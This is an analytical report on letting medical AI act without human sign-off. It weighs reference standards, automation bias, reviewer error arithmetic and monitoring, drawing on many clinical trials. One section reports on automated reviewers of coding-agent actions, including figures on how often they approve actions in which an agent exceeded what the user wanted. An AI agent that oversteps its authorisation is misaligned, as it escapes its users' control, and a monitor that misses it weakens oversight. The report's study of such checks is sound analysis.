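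In 2025, Cochrane and three other evidence organisations published a joint position on AI that supports the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. The position allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must use AI with human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The position sets no minimum recall for all tools, and it doesn't make clear whether "oversight" means a person reading every record or checking a sample. Given the otto-SR figures, requiring two human screeners would be hard to justify on accuracy alone, but a team working on a new topic should still test the model on records whose correct answers the team knows.

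### Code changes and the actions of AI agents

Software developers use another check for AI agents, which edit code, run commands and carry out other tasks in several steps. A second model examines each proposed action or code change and approves or blocks it. No person signs off what it approves. Like random checks, this replaces human approval, but it covers every action and change instead of a sample.

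Developers measure these automated reviewers by how often they approve harmful actions and how often they block harmless ones. When Anthropic introduced such a reviewer for its coding agent in March 2026, it reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and approved 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if ten in every 10,000 actions overstepped in this way, the reviewer would stop about eight, approve about two and block about 40 harmless actions.

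Two false approvals may be tolerable if the team can reverse them. Programmers store earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change, and automated tests may expose it before customers receive the software. But nobody can take back a sent email, and deleted data may have no backup. Keeping human sign-off for actions like these makes sense even when the automated reviewer is just as accurate on them.

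### Why sampling protects documents better than patients

Lawyers can hold a whole batch of documents until they have tested a sample. If the model missed too many documents in the sample, they retrain it or rewrite its instructions and run the review again, losing only time and money. If someone finds the gap later, a court can order production of the missing documents or extend the deadline.

Most medical decisions take effect one at a time, often before there is a batch to sample, and random checks can then protect only later patients. For example, a patient whom an AI clears at an eye clinic goes home that day, and one whose prescription it renews may already be taking the tablets when the sample is drawn.

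Missing some relevant documents may also do little harm, because documents often repeat one another. A party that receives 80% of the relevant emails may still learn nearly everything it needs. In cancer screening, by contrast, a sensitivity of 80% means that one in five people with cancer goes undiagnosed, and finding the disease in the other four does not help the fifth.

Checking the sample is also harder in medicine. A lawyer who knows the case can usually decide within minutes whether an email is relevant, but a radiologist who rereads a cleared mammogram can give only a second opinion. A missed cancer may not be discovered until it grows large enough to notice.

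Some medical work arrives in batches that can wait, such as Britain's backlog of unreported X-rays. If the law allowed it, a hospital could run an AI over its backlog, hold the AI's all-clears, and have radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays before releasing any results. If the radiologists found too many misses, they could read the rest themselves before any patient received a wrong all-clear. Sampling would still leave some errors undetected, so the hospital would have to decide in advance how many it could accept.

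## Whose performance an AI must match

How many errors a hospital should accept from an AI depends on what the hospital compares the AI with. An AI that misses one cancer in 10 looks poor compared with a specialist who misses one in 20, but good if the alternative is a year's wait for an appointment. People who disagree about autonomous AI are often making different comparisons, five of which are common.

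| Standard | Who tends to favour it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory result or a reading centre's grade | Advocates of a trial against a fixed accuracy bar | It can expose mistakes that doctors also make |
| The consensus of an expert panel | People who would examine AI as boards examine doctors | Many medical questions have no laboratory answer |
| The median clinician | The same people, especially those who want a licence for AI | Patients already rely on doctors of average skill |
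| The care patients would otherwise get | Utah's AI office and others who want to widen access | The real alternative may be a hurried approval or no appointment |
| Patients' later health | Critics of the current evidence | A correct answer does no good if it changes nothing for the patient |

Defenders of human sign-off, such as the Utah Medical Licensing Board, usually have a more demanding standard in mind, that of a doctor who thinks carefully about every case.

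Axios reports that the FDA suggests both the panel and the median clinician as benchmarks for generative devices. An AI can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose three doctors are each right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, because when one doctor is wrong, the other two are usually right and outvote them. An AI that is right 85% of the time would therefore beat the median doctor but lose to the panel. Real doctors tend to find the same cases hard, so a real panel would outperform the median doctor by less.

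The FDA also leaves open whether an AI should be compared with a generalist or a specialist. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency might score the device alone or together with a clinician, depending on the intended use. A hospital thinking of letting an AI act alone should compare it with the same software advising a doctor, since the hospital could often choose that instead.

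### One retinal system, two scores

Changing the reference standard can change a system's score by almost 18 percentage points, even when the software stays the same. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the IDx-DR software that works with a cheaper, handheld camera on 626 people with diabetes enrolled at eight primary care practices. The camera takes one photograph of each eye, with less contrast and a smaller area of the retina in view than the original tabletop camera provides.

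The researchers scored the AI against two standards from the Wisconsin reading centre. For the looser standard, called level II, the centre's graders looked at the same handheld photographs as the AI. For the stricter one, level I, they used wide stereoscopic photographs and a scan for swelling, as in the original IDx-DR trial.

| | Against level II | Against level I |
|---|---|---|
| AI's sensitivity | 97.3% | 79.6% |
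| AI's specificity | 82.7% | 88.4% |
| Graders' sensitivity, using the handheld photographs | They are the standard | 67.2% |
| Graders' specificity, using the handheld photographs | They are the standard | 99.8% |

The gap arises mainly because some disease lay outside the area shown in the handheld photographs. Neither the AI nor the graders could see it, so the AI's all-clear counts as correct under level II. The AI missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Graders looking at the same photographs missed those 14 and nine others.

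Level II shows whether the AI reads a photograph as an expert would. A patient wants to know whether they have the disease, and only level I comes close to measuring that. Level I also scores both the AI and the graders, so they can be compared. In 1,000 eyes with the trial's 29% rate of disease, the AI would find about 36 more diseased eyes than the graders and raise about 81 more false alarms. Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that the AI outperforms the experts, which is true of sensitivity but leaves out the additional false alarms.

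The trial set its pass marks against level I. The AI only just passed, with the lower end of its sensitivity interval at 75.1% when it had to exceed 75%. The graders failed the same test. The AI's 79.6% sensitivity includes a statistical adjustment that gives severe disease more weight. In a worst-case analysis that counts unreadable eyes as misses, the AI found 220 of 341 diseased eyes. About 30 of the 341 were unreadable, so its unadjusted sensitivity in the readable eyes was apparently closer to 71%.

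Most medical AI that reads images has been tested only against a level II standard or a weaker one, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. A clinic choosing between a device with 97% sensitivity and one with 80% could therefore easily buy the worse one.

### Which doctors MAI-DxO beat

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

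The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduced the benchmark, in which a physician or AI starts with a short summary and asks for more information. A separate model holds the case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests, so ordering everything is not a good strategy.

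The physicians' score depended on their working conditions. They scored 22% without books or the internet, according to Blanco (2026) in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*. Medical Economics reported that physicians in Microsoft's 2025 version of the study could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new comparison was considerably fairer because physicians could look things up.

凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that difficult cases like these usually go to specialists or to teams from several fields, and that the study did not include specialists. The 36% is a fair standard for a clinic whose patients have no access to a specialist, but it is far too low for a teaching hospital.

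The emergency cases, which came from a database of American emergency visits, are closer to ordinary work, and the AI's lead was smaller. The doctors' score of 47% is surprisingly low for common presentations, but the test scored only the diagnosis. Emergency doctors can treat someone well by recognising that they need admission, even if the exact diagnosis comes later, so the score probably doesn't mean that they fail half their patients.

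Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Real patients may forget symptoms or get worse while waiting for a blood test, and doctors have to examine them. The journal cases all involve illnesses unusual enough to publish, so they can't show whether the AI would avoid unnecessary tests and treatment for healthy people. The underlying models may also have been trained on some of the cases, since the journal had already published them. The simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

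In a study published in April, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, grading its diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Together the two studies are strong evidence that AI can now reason about a written case better than a typical generalist, but weaker evidence about an AI that has to get the facts from a patient itself.

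### The care patients would otherwise get

The handheld retinal system is less sensitive than the original. It found 81.5% of patients with the disease in its trial, compared with 87.2% for IDx-DR. Abràmoff and colleagues defend the trade by counting everyone with the disease, including people whom nobody tests:

share of all cases found = sensitivity × share of patients with readable photographs × share of people tested

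By this measure, the handheld version finds more disease than the tabletop one if it reaches at least 7% more people. That seems likely, because it is cheaper and smaller, and practices already own thousands of the cameras.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims in which 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye exams, and they put clinicians' sensitivity at 30% to 40%. Multiplying the two, as in the same formula, suggests that existing care finds only about 5% or 6% of cases. The handheld AI would find about 12% by testing the same number of people.

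These inputs are uncertain, though. The clinicians' figure rests on two studies, and the report on the original IDx-DR trial also cited one in which ophthalmologists found 73% of cases. If clinicians find 73% of cases among the people they examine, and 45% of people attend, existing care finds about a third of all cases, and the AI would have to test over 40% of people with diabetes to match it. The AI may well do so, but how impressive it looks depends largely on which estimates are used.

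This comparator is also easy to abuse, because almost any test finds more disease than no test. It is fair for people who would otherwise go untested, but if patients take the AI exam instead of seeing an eye specialist, the fair comparator is the specialist. Utah's prescription service probably has customers of both kinds, since some people there have no regular doctor and others just want a quicker renewal. The state could report results for the two groups separately.

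### A retinal bar for patients' messages

When a task has no established standard, researchers sometimes borrow one. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could identify the messages that described a hazard among 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians read every message without seeing the AI's answer or, at first, each other's. They judged that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as a heart problem or a complication of pregnancy.

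Basu and colleagues required a system to have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80% to count as ready to work without a physician. They based this standard on the IDx-DR trial, which used slightly different thresholds. No system they tested met the standard.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% |
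| Best balanced single tool, a classifier trained on similar messages | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Best balanced combination of tools | 68.5% | 57.5% |

Two arrangements did meet a second target, which required only high sensitivity, with clinicians reading every flagged message. One caught 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. A random selection of 729 would have caught about 73%. The other caught 93.9% but flagged 878, so clinicians would still have to read nearly all the messages.

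The language models' scores may partly reflect the set-up. Each model saw a single message and had to answer at once, whereas a nurse who reads "chest feels weird again" can ask what happened last time. Stronger models have also come out since. The result is still a useful warning about invented test cases. Patients used slang three times as often as the physicians who scripted a comparison set, and wrote more simply. Hazards were one-eighth as common in the patients' messages as in the scripted ones.

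The standard borrowed from retinal screening is harder to defend. A patient whom the AI misses in retinal screening usually has mild disease and should be tested again within a year or so, but someone whose text about an overdose is missed may not get another chance at help. Among 1,000 messages, a system that just met that standard would miss about 16 hazards and raise about 184 false alarms, and few clinics would let it run unsupervised.

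But a system below the bar might still be an improvement. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read such messages first, and the study did not measure how many hazards they catch. An AI with 70% sensitivity would help if they catch half, but if they catch 95%, replacing them with an AI that just met the bar would be dangerous.

### Why high agreement can mislead

The three physicians agreed closely on whether a message described a hazard, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. If each of them flagged about 8% of messages, any two would have agreed on about 97%, but nearly all of that agreement would have been on messages that both considered harmless. When one physician saw a hazard, a second would have seen it only about five times in six.

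There is also a limit to how often two good readers can agree. Suppose two readers are each right about 95% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%

If two readers make mistakes independently, each must be right about 99% of the time for them to agree 98% of the time. Agreement of 98% therefore implies either that the cases are very easy or that the readers make the same mistakes.

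The next table compares three AIs with a physician who is right 95% of the time.

| The AI | Agreement with the physician |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes | 90.5% |
| Right 95% of the time, with exactly the physician's mistakes | 100% |

An AI that copied all the physician's mistakes would meet the 98% requirement that Utah set for Legion, while a perfect AI would fail it. In the prescribing pilots, the physician and the AI are quite likely to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same answers from the patient. If the patient forgot to mention a fall, both may renew a blood thinner.

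Most renewals are probably easy, so an AI could also exceed 98% by making good decisions. In a more informative test, a physician would decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. Someone with better information, for example from laboratory results or a phone call to the patient, would then investigate every disagreement. They would also check some of the cases on which the physician and the AI agreed, because both could have made the same mistake.

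Shared mistakes also go unnoticed when an expert panel decides which answers are correct. But experts can notice risks that an automatic score would miss, according to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025).

### Whether patients do better

Neither accuracy nor agreement measures what patients want, which is better health. Only three of the 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices in Lunde's survey had a study of patients' outcomes, and only 12 had posted results from a registered prospective trial. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients. Lunde blames this on the cost and difficulty of large trials, weak financial incentives, and a system that lets makers rely on a device's similarity to an earlier one. Lunde wants regulators and hospitals to treat a device as ready only when it has shown a lasting benefit to patients.

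Defenders of accuracy trials reply that this asks for the same proof twice. If earlier trials have established that treating a disease prevents harm, a new test only has to find the same disease. For example, companies don't repeat trials of blood pressure drugs when they make a new blood pressure cuff.

Diabetic retinopathy fits this argument well. In older studies, untreated eyes that met the threshold for referral had about an 18.5% risk of reaching the most advanced stage within three years, compared with at most 1.8% for eyes with little or no disease. Level I grades come from the same severity scale, so accuracy against level I gives some indication of a patient's future sight.

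Abràmoff and colleagues apply those risks directly to the AI's results, which overstates the difference in risk because some of the results are wrong. In their trial, about 29% of positive results and 12% of negative ones were mistaken. After correcting for these errors, the risks would be roughly 14% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one, which is a smaller gap but still large enough to guide treatment.

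The argument also assumes that patients get the treatment. The Bangladeshi clinic completed more visits with its AI but did not schedule more treatment for diabetic eye disease. The AI must also find the same kind of disease that doctors treated in the earlier trials. A mammography system that found extra tumours too slow-growing to cause harm would score well on detection, but the women would have surgery they did not need.

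Accuracy is a much weaker substitute for outcomes in the other tasks. Trials of a blood thinner can show that it prevents strokes, but not that a particular patient should still be taking it after a year of falls and a new kidney problem. Correctly diagnosing a rare disease, as MAI-DxO often does, helps only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time.

Outcome studies can be slow, because diabetes takes years to cause loss of sight and the maker may have replaced the software by then. Researchers can measure an intermediate step sooner, such as whether patients with a positive result started treatment. Utah could measure outcomes directly and fairly quickly, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner can put a patient in hospital within weeks.

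## Whether human sign-off catches AI errors

The AMA's case for sign-off depends on doctors noticing when the AI is wrong. Critics such as Zeke Emanuel think having a doctor review the AI's decisions may make care worse. A doctor can approve a wrong decision because the AI made it, or replace a right decision with a wrong one.

### How a careful reviewer can fail to help

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who reads every case catches half of the errors, which removes ten, but also wrongly overrules 1% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds an average of 9.8. The review therefore reduces the expected number of errors only from 20 to 19.8.

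In general, sign-off reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is again the AI's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Put another way, *s* divided by *f* has to exceed (1 − *e*) / *e*.

| AI's error rate | How many times larger than *f* the reviewer's *s* must be |
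|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.5% | 199 |

A doctor whose second look improves a mediocre system can therefore make a very good one worse, without having become any less skilled.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Multiplying each side by the harm its errors do accounts for this. A radiologist who rechecks cleared mammograms might find one cancer for every ten women recalled unnecessarily, and many screening programmes would accept that ratio.

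### Approving the AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, which are following incorrect advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Doctors mainly risk the first error when approving prescriptions and the second when approving all-clears.

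In the experiment closest to everyday sign-off, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to Epocrates. That suggests an *s* of only about 25% to 35%. Some physicians evidently edited a draft but left the error in, so a log of edits would overstate how many errors they caught. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

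Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered GPT-4o recommendations on six written cases. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

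AI errors can mislead specialists too. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In a smaller study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that an AI had failed to flag was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This weakens the case for having radiologists sign off an AI's all-clears, because the all-clear itself may make a cancer harder to notice.

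Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors also don't always defer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. But those physicians were seeing the patients themselves, and someone approving a queue of decisions usually doesn't.

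### Overruling the AI when it is right

Critics also complain that doctors ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

Later studies found that AI helped doctors more. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave GPT-5's suggestions on complex kidney cases to clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice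 questions, then showed them answers and sources from CORA, a system built on Llama 4 Scout.

| | AI | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5%, implied by the published counts |

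In each study the AI alone had the highest score, though in the first its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. The last two columns, which compare assisted doctors with the AI alone, are the relevant ones for deciding whether to require sign-off. Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, which is a reason to give them AI but doesn't show that adding a doctor improves on the AI's own score.

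The dermatology study's counts give *s* and *f* if CORA's answer is treated as the decision under review, although Chanda and colleagues did not ask the physicians to approve anything. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (*s* = 34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that CORA got right (*f* = 10%). At that error rate, *s* had to be seven times *f* for the physicians to remove as many errors as they added, and it was only about three times *f*.

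The questions came from existing benchmarks that could have been in Llama's training data. On newer cases with free-text answers, CORA running on a Llama 4 model was right only 62% of the time, and doctors might well improve on that. Like the MAI-DxO comparison, all three studies used written cases, so the AI didn't have to get facts from a patient.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases that clinicians had first got wrong, and the clinicians corrected their answer in only 85 of them. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 seem to include every initially right answer, and GPT-5 probably agreed with most of them, so this is limited evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

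Radiologists have shown the same reluctance, known as automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them. Its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its readings too little weight.

Clinicians also fail to follow good AI advice when treating real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, in 16 Kenyan clinics, of an AI that raised a red alert when a clinician's notes suggested a serious mistake. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians fully followed 195. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified, and few of those can have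 been cases of following bad advice, because so few outputs were bad. Here the AI was checking the clinicians, the reverse of sign-off, but in both arrangements the person makes the final decision. Patients whose clinicians had the AI did not have significantly fewer treatment failures.

### An AI alone against an AI with a doctor

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), a Canadian trial, randomised 467 patients having a colonoscopy into two groups. In one group, the AI classified polyps of 5 millimetres or less by itself. In the other, an endoscopist made the diagnosis after seeing the AI's. The pathologist's result was the reference standard.

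The AI alone correctly diagnosed 77.2% of polyps, compared with 72.1% for the endoscopists using AI. The trial showed that the AI alone was non-inferior, but not that it was better. The difference was clearer in the timing of the next colonoscopy, where the AI's diagnoses led to the same date as the pathologist's for 91.5% of patients, compared with 82.1% for the endoscopists using AI. American gastroenterologists ask for at least 90% agreement on this measure before a doctor may discard a polyp untested. Only the AI alone reached that figure, though its confidence interval extended down to 86.9%.

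Douglas Rex, a gastroenterologist, considers this gap an artefact. In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, Rex points out that the endoscopists could also label a tiny polyp a sessile serrated lesion, a type that can become cancer. Neither doctors nor current software can reliably tell these from harmless polyps at that size, so the option gave the doctors an extra way to be wrong. Rex's objection weakens the trial as a comparison of skill, but the result still counts as a test of sign-off, because reviewers in practice can also overrule the AI on grounds they can't judge well. A hospital could remove that option and would probably get better results from the same doctors.

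Leaving polyps in place safely requires a negative predictive value of at least 90% for adenomas. Early results from the trial, in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024), put it at only 72.5% for the AI alone and 74.8% for the AI with an endoscopist. A later study of 754 small polyps, *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the endoscopist added so little. The AI diagnoses that endoscopists accepted were wrong 10.9% of the time when the polyp was classified as precancerous and 31.3% of the time when it was classified as harmless, an error that could leave a precancerous growth behind.

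### Reviewers who did help

Human review works very well on some kinds of AI output. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The drafts had so many errors that checking would have helped even if reviewers had introduced a few new ones.

The errors in such documents can also be easy to recognise. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked on it, all but the least experienced removed the error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists searched 200 reports for planted mistakes, such as a left-right mix-up, and found 80% to 89% of them. They knew they were looking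 for errors, which is a different frame of mind from approving work that is nearly always right. Omissions are harder to catch in any document, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there.

Another approach is to collect the person's opinion separately and combine it with the AI's. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians judged whether part of a fetus's brain was missing and stated how confident they were. A formula then averaged their confidence with the AI's. The AI alone was right about 97% of the time, senior clinicians 96.8%, and the combination 98.1%. There were only 100 cases, so the improvement was about one case, but the method does prevent clinicians from simply accepting or overriding the AI's answer.

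*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But when the AI is good, this can make their final decisions worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who decided first. Deciding first also doesn't protect against over-reliance if the doctor gives the initial answer little thought. In the kidney trial, clinicians who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions were right only 25.4% of the time beforehand, compared with 37.2% for those who expected no help, perhaps because they made less effort.

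The doctor's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI, and the AI's from the doctor, until both are final.

More time may help. In a trial with 92 physicians, those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on treatment decisions and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time could have caused part of the gain, but it would also use up much of the time AI could save on quick tasks such as renewing a prescription.

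Explanations are a less dependable aid. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the AI displayed a visual explanation. Cited sources can also mislead. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right before seeing CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working out one's own. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a scan, but checking a complicated diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making it.

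*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google sign-off system in which an AI interviewed actors playing patients without giving them any advice, then wrote a summary and a draft message containing a diagnosis and plan. The supervising physician could read the whole conversation, edit the draft, authorise it, or contact the patient instead. Across 60 scenarios, the final decisions were better when the AI did the interviews than when clinicians did them under the same restrictions. Physicians supervised all the groups, so this comparison shows the benefit of the AI's interviews but doesn't measure how much the supervision added.

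### Rare errors in a long queue

The experiments on wrong advice contained far more errors than a system fit to act alone would make. The AI was wrong in four of 18 messages, 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six written cases. In the Moscow X-ray study, about one in 1,100 cleared X-rays was abnormal. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. At that pace, a radiologist rechecking cleared X-rays would see one missed abnormality about every 11 working days.

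None of the experiments reproduces those conditions. People who have approved 1,000 correct answers in a row have good reason to expect the next to be correct, so they will probably look less closely than volunteers who see several mistakes in an hour. But reviewers may also be more alert than volunteers because real patients are at stake. The experiments' catch rates are therefore a poor guide to routine work and could be too high or too low.

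The evidence on effort is better. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Many approval screens also make refusing more work, since accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written reason. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

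When AI errors are rare, even a few wrong overrules can also outweigh the errors that sign-off catches. If one all-clear in 1,100 is wrong and the radiologist catches half of these, sign-off reduces the number of errors only if the radiologist wrongly overrules fewer than about one correct all-clear in 2,200. A hospital could measure both rates for its own reviewers by adding unmarked cases with known answers to the queue, some where the AI is right and some where it is wrong, and counting how many of each the reviewers change.

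### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Reviewers can catch errors only if they stay good at the task, which may be difficult if the AI does most of it. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez cautions that a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

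A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
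| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's results were significantly better with AI than before, but neither group showed a lasting gain or loss. The trial doesn't refute the Polish finding, because the experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also didn't help the experienced endoscopists while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

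In both countries, doctors using the AI still examined the whole bowel themselves. A radiologist who stops seeing normal X-rays because an AI clears them loses much more practice than those doctors did, and neither study can show how that would affect the radiologist's skill.

### When a signature protects the patient

The consequences of a reviewer's objection matter as much as how often the reviewer is right. In Utah, when one physician questioned a renewal that Doctronic's AI had recommended, a second physician sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. If the second physicians were right, the first ones raised about two needless objections for each useful one. These objections were requests for more information, so a needless one usually meant only another question or a short delay for the patient. The same record would be poor if every objection meant refusing the drug.

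Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, tested a similar rule for polyps. A polyp skips the laboratory only if the AI and the endoscopist agree on what it is. If the endoscopist wrongly doubts the AI, the hospital runs an unnecessary laboratory test, but the patient is not harmed. The two can still make the same mistake, so the endoscopist should form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

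Human sign-off is a real safeguard when the reviewer can judge the case independently, has time to do so, and can send doubtful cases for a better test. It helps most when the AI makes fairly frequent mistakes or when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as what the patient said on the phone.

Laws that require a human decision rarely guarantee that the person has the time and skill to find an error. An insurer's doctor who signs refusals in batches, at 1.2 seconds each, doesn't have the time. A primary care doctor asked to approve IDx-DR's results would have time but usually couldn't interpret the retinal photographs. In both cases the signature mainly determines who is responsible for a mistake, which can matter a great deal to a patient seeking compensation but does almost nothing to prevent the injury.

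## Sample size, monitoring and withdrawal

Where human sign-off catches few errors, patients depend on the test an AI passed before it began to act alone and on the checks that follow. Both rely on counting errors in a limited number of cases. Serious errors are rare, so the count can be zero even when the AI's rate of serious errors is too high.

### What a clean record proves

If physicians review an AI's first 250 prescription renewals and find no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* unrelated cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, a rule of thumb that document reviewers also use. At a rate of 1.2%, a service that renews 1,000 prescriptions a week would make about 12 serious errors a week.

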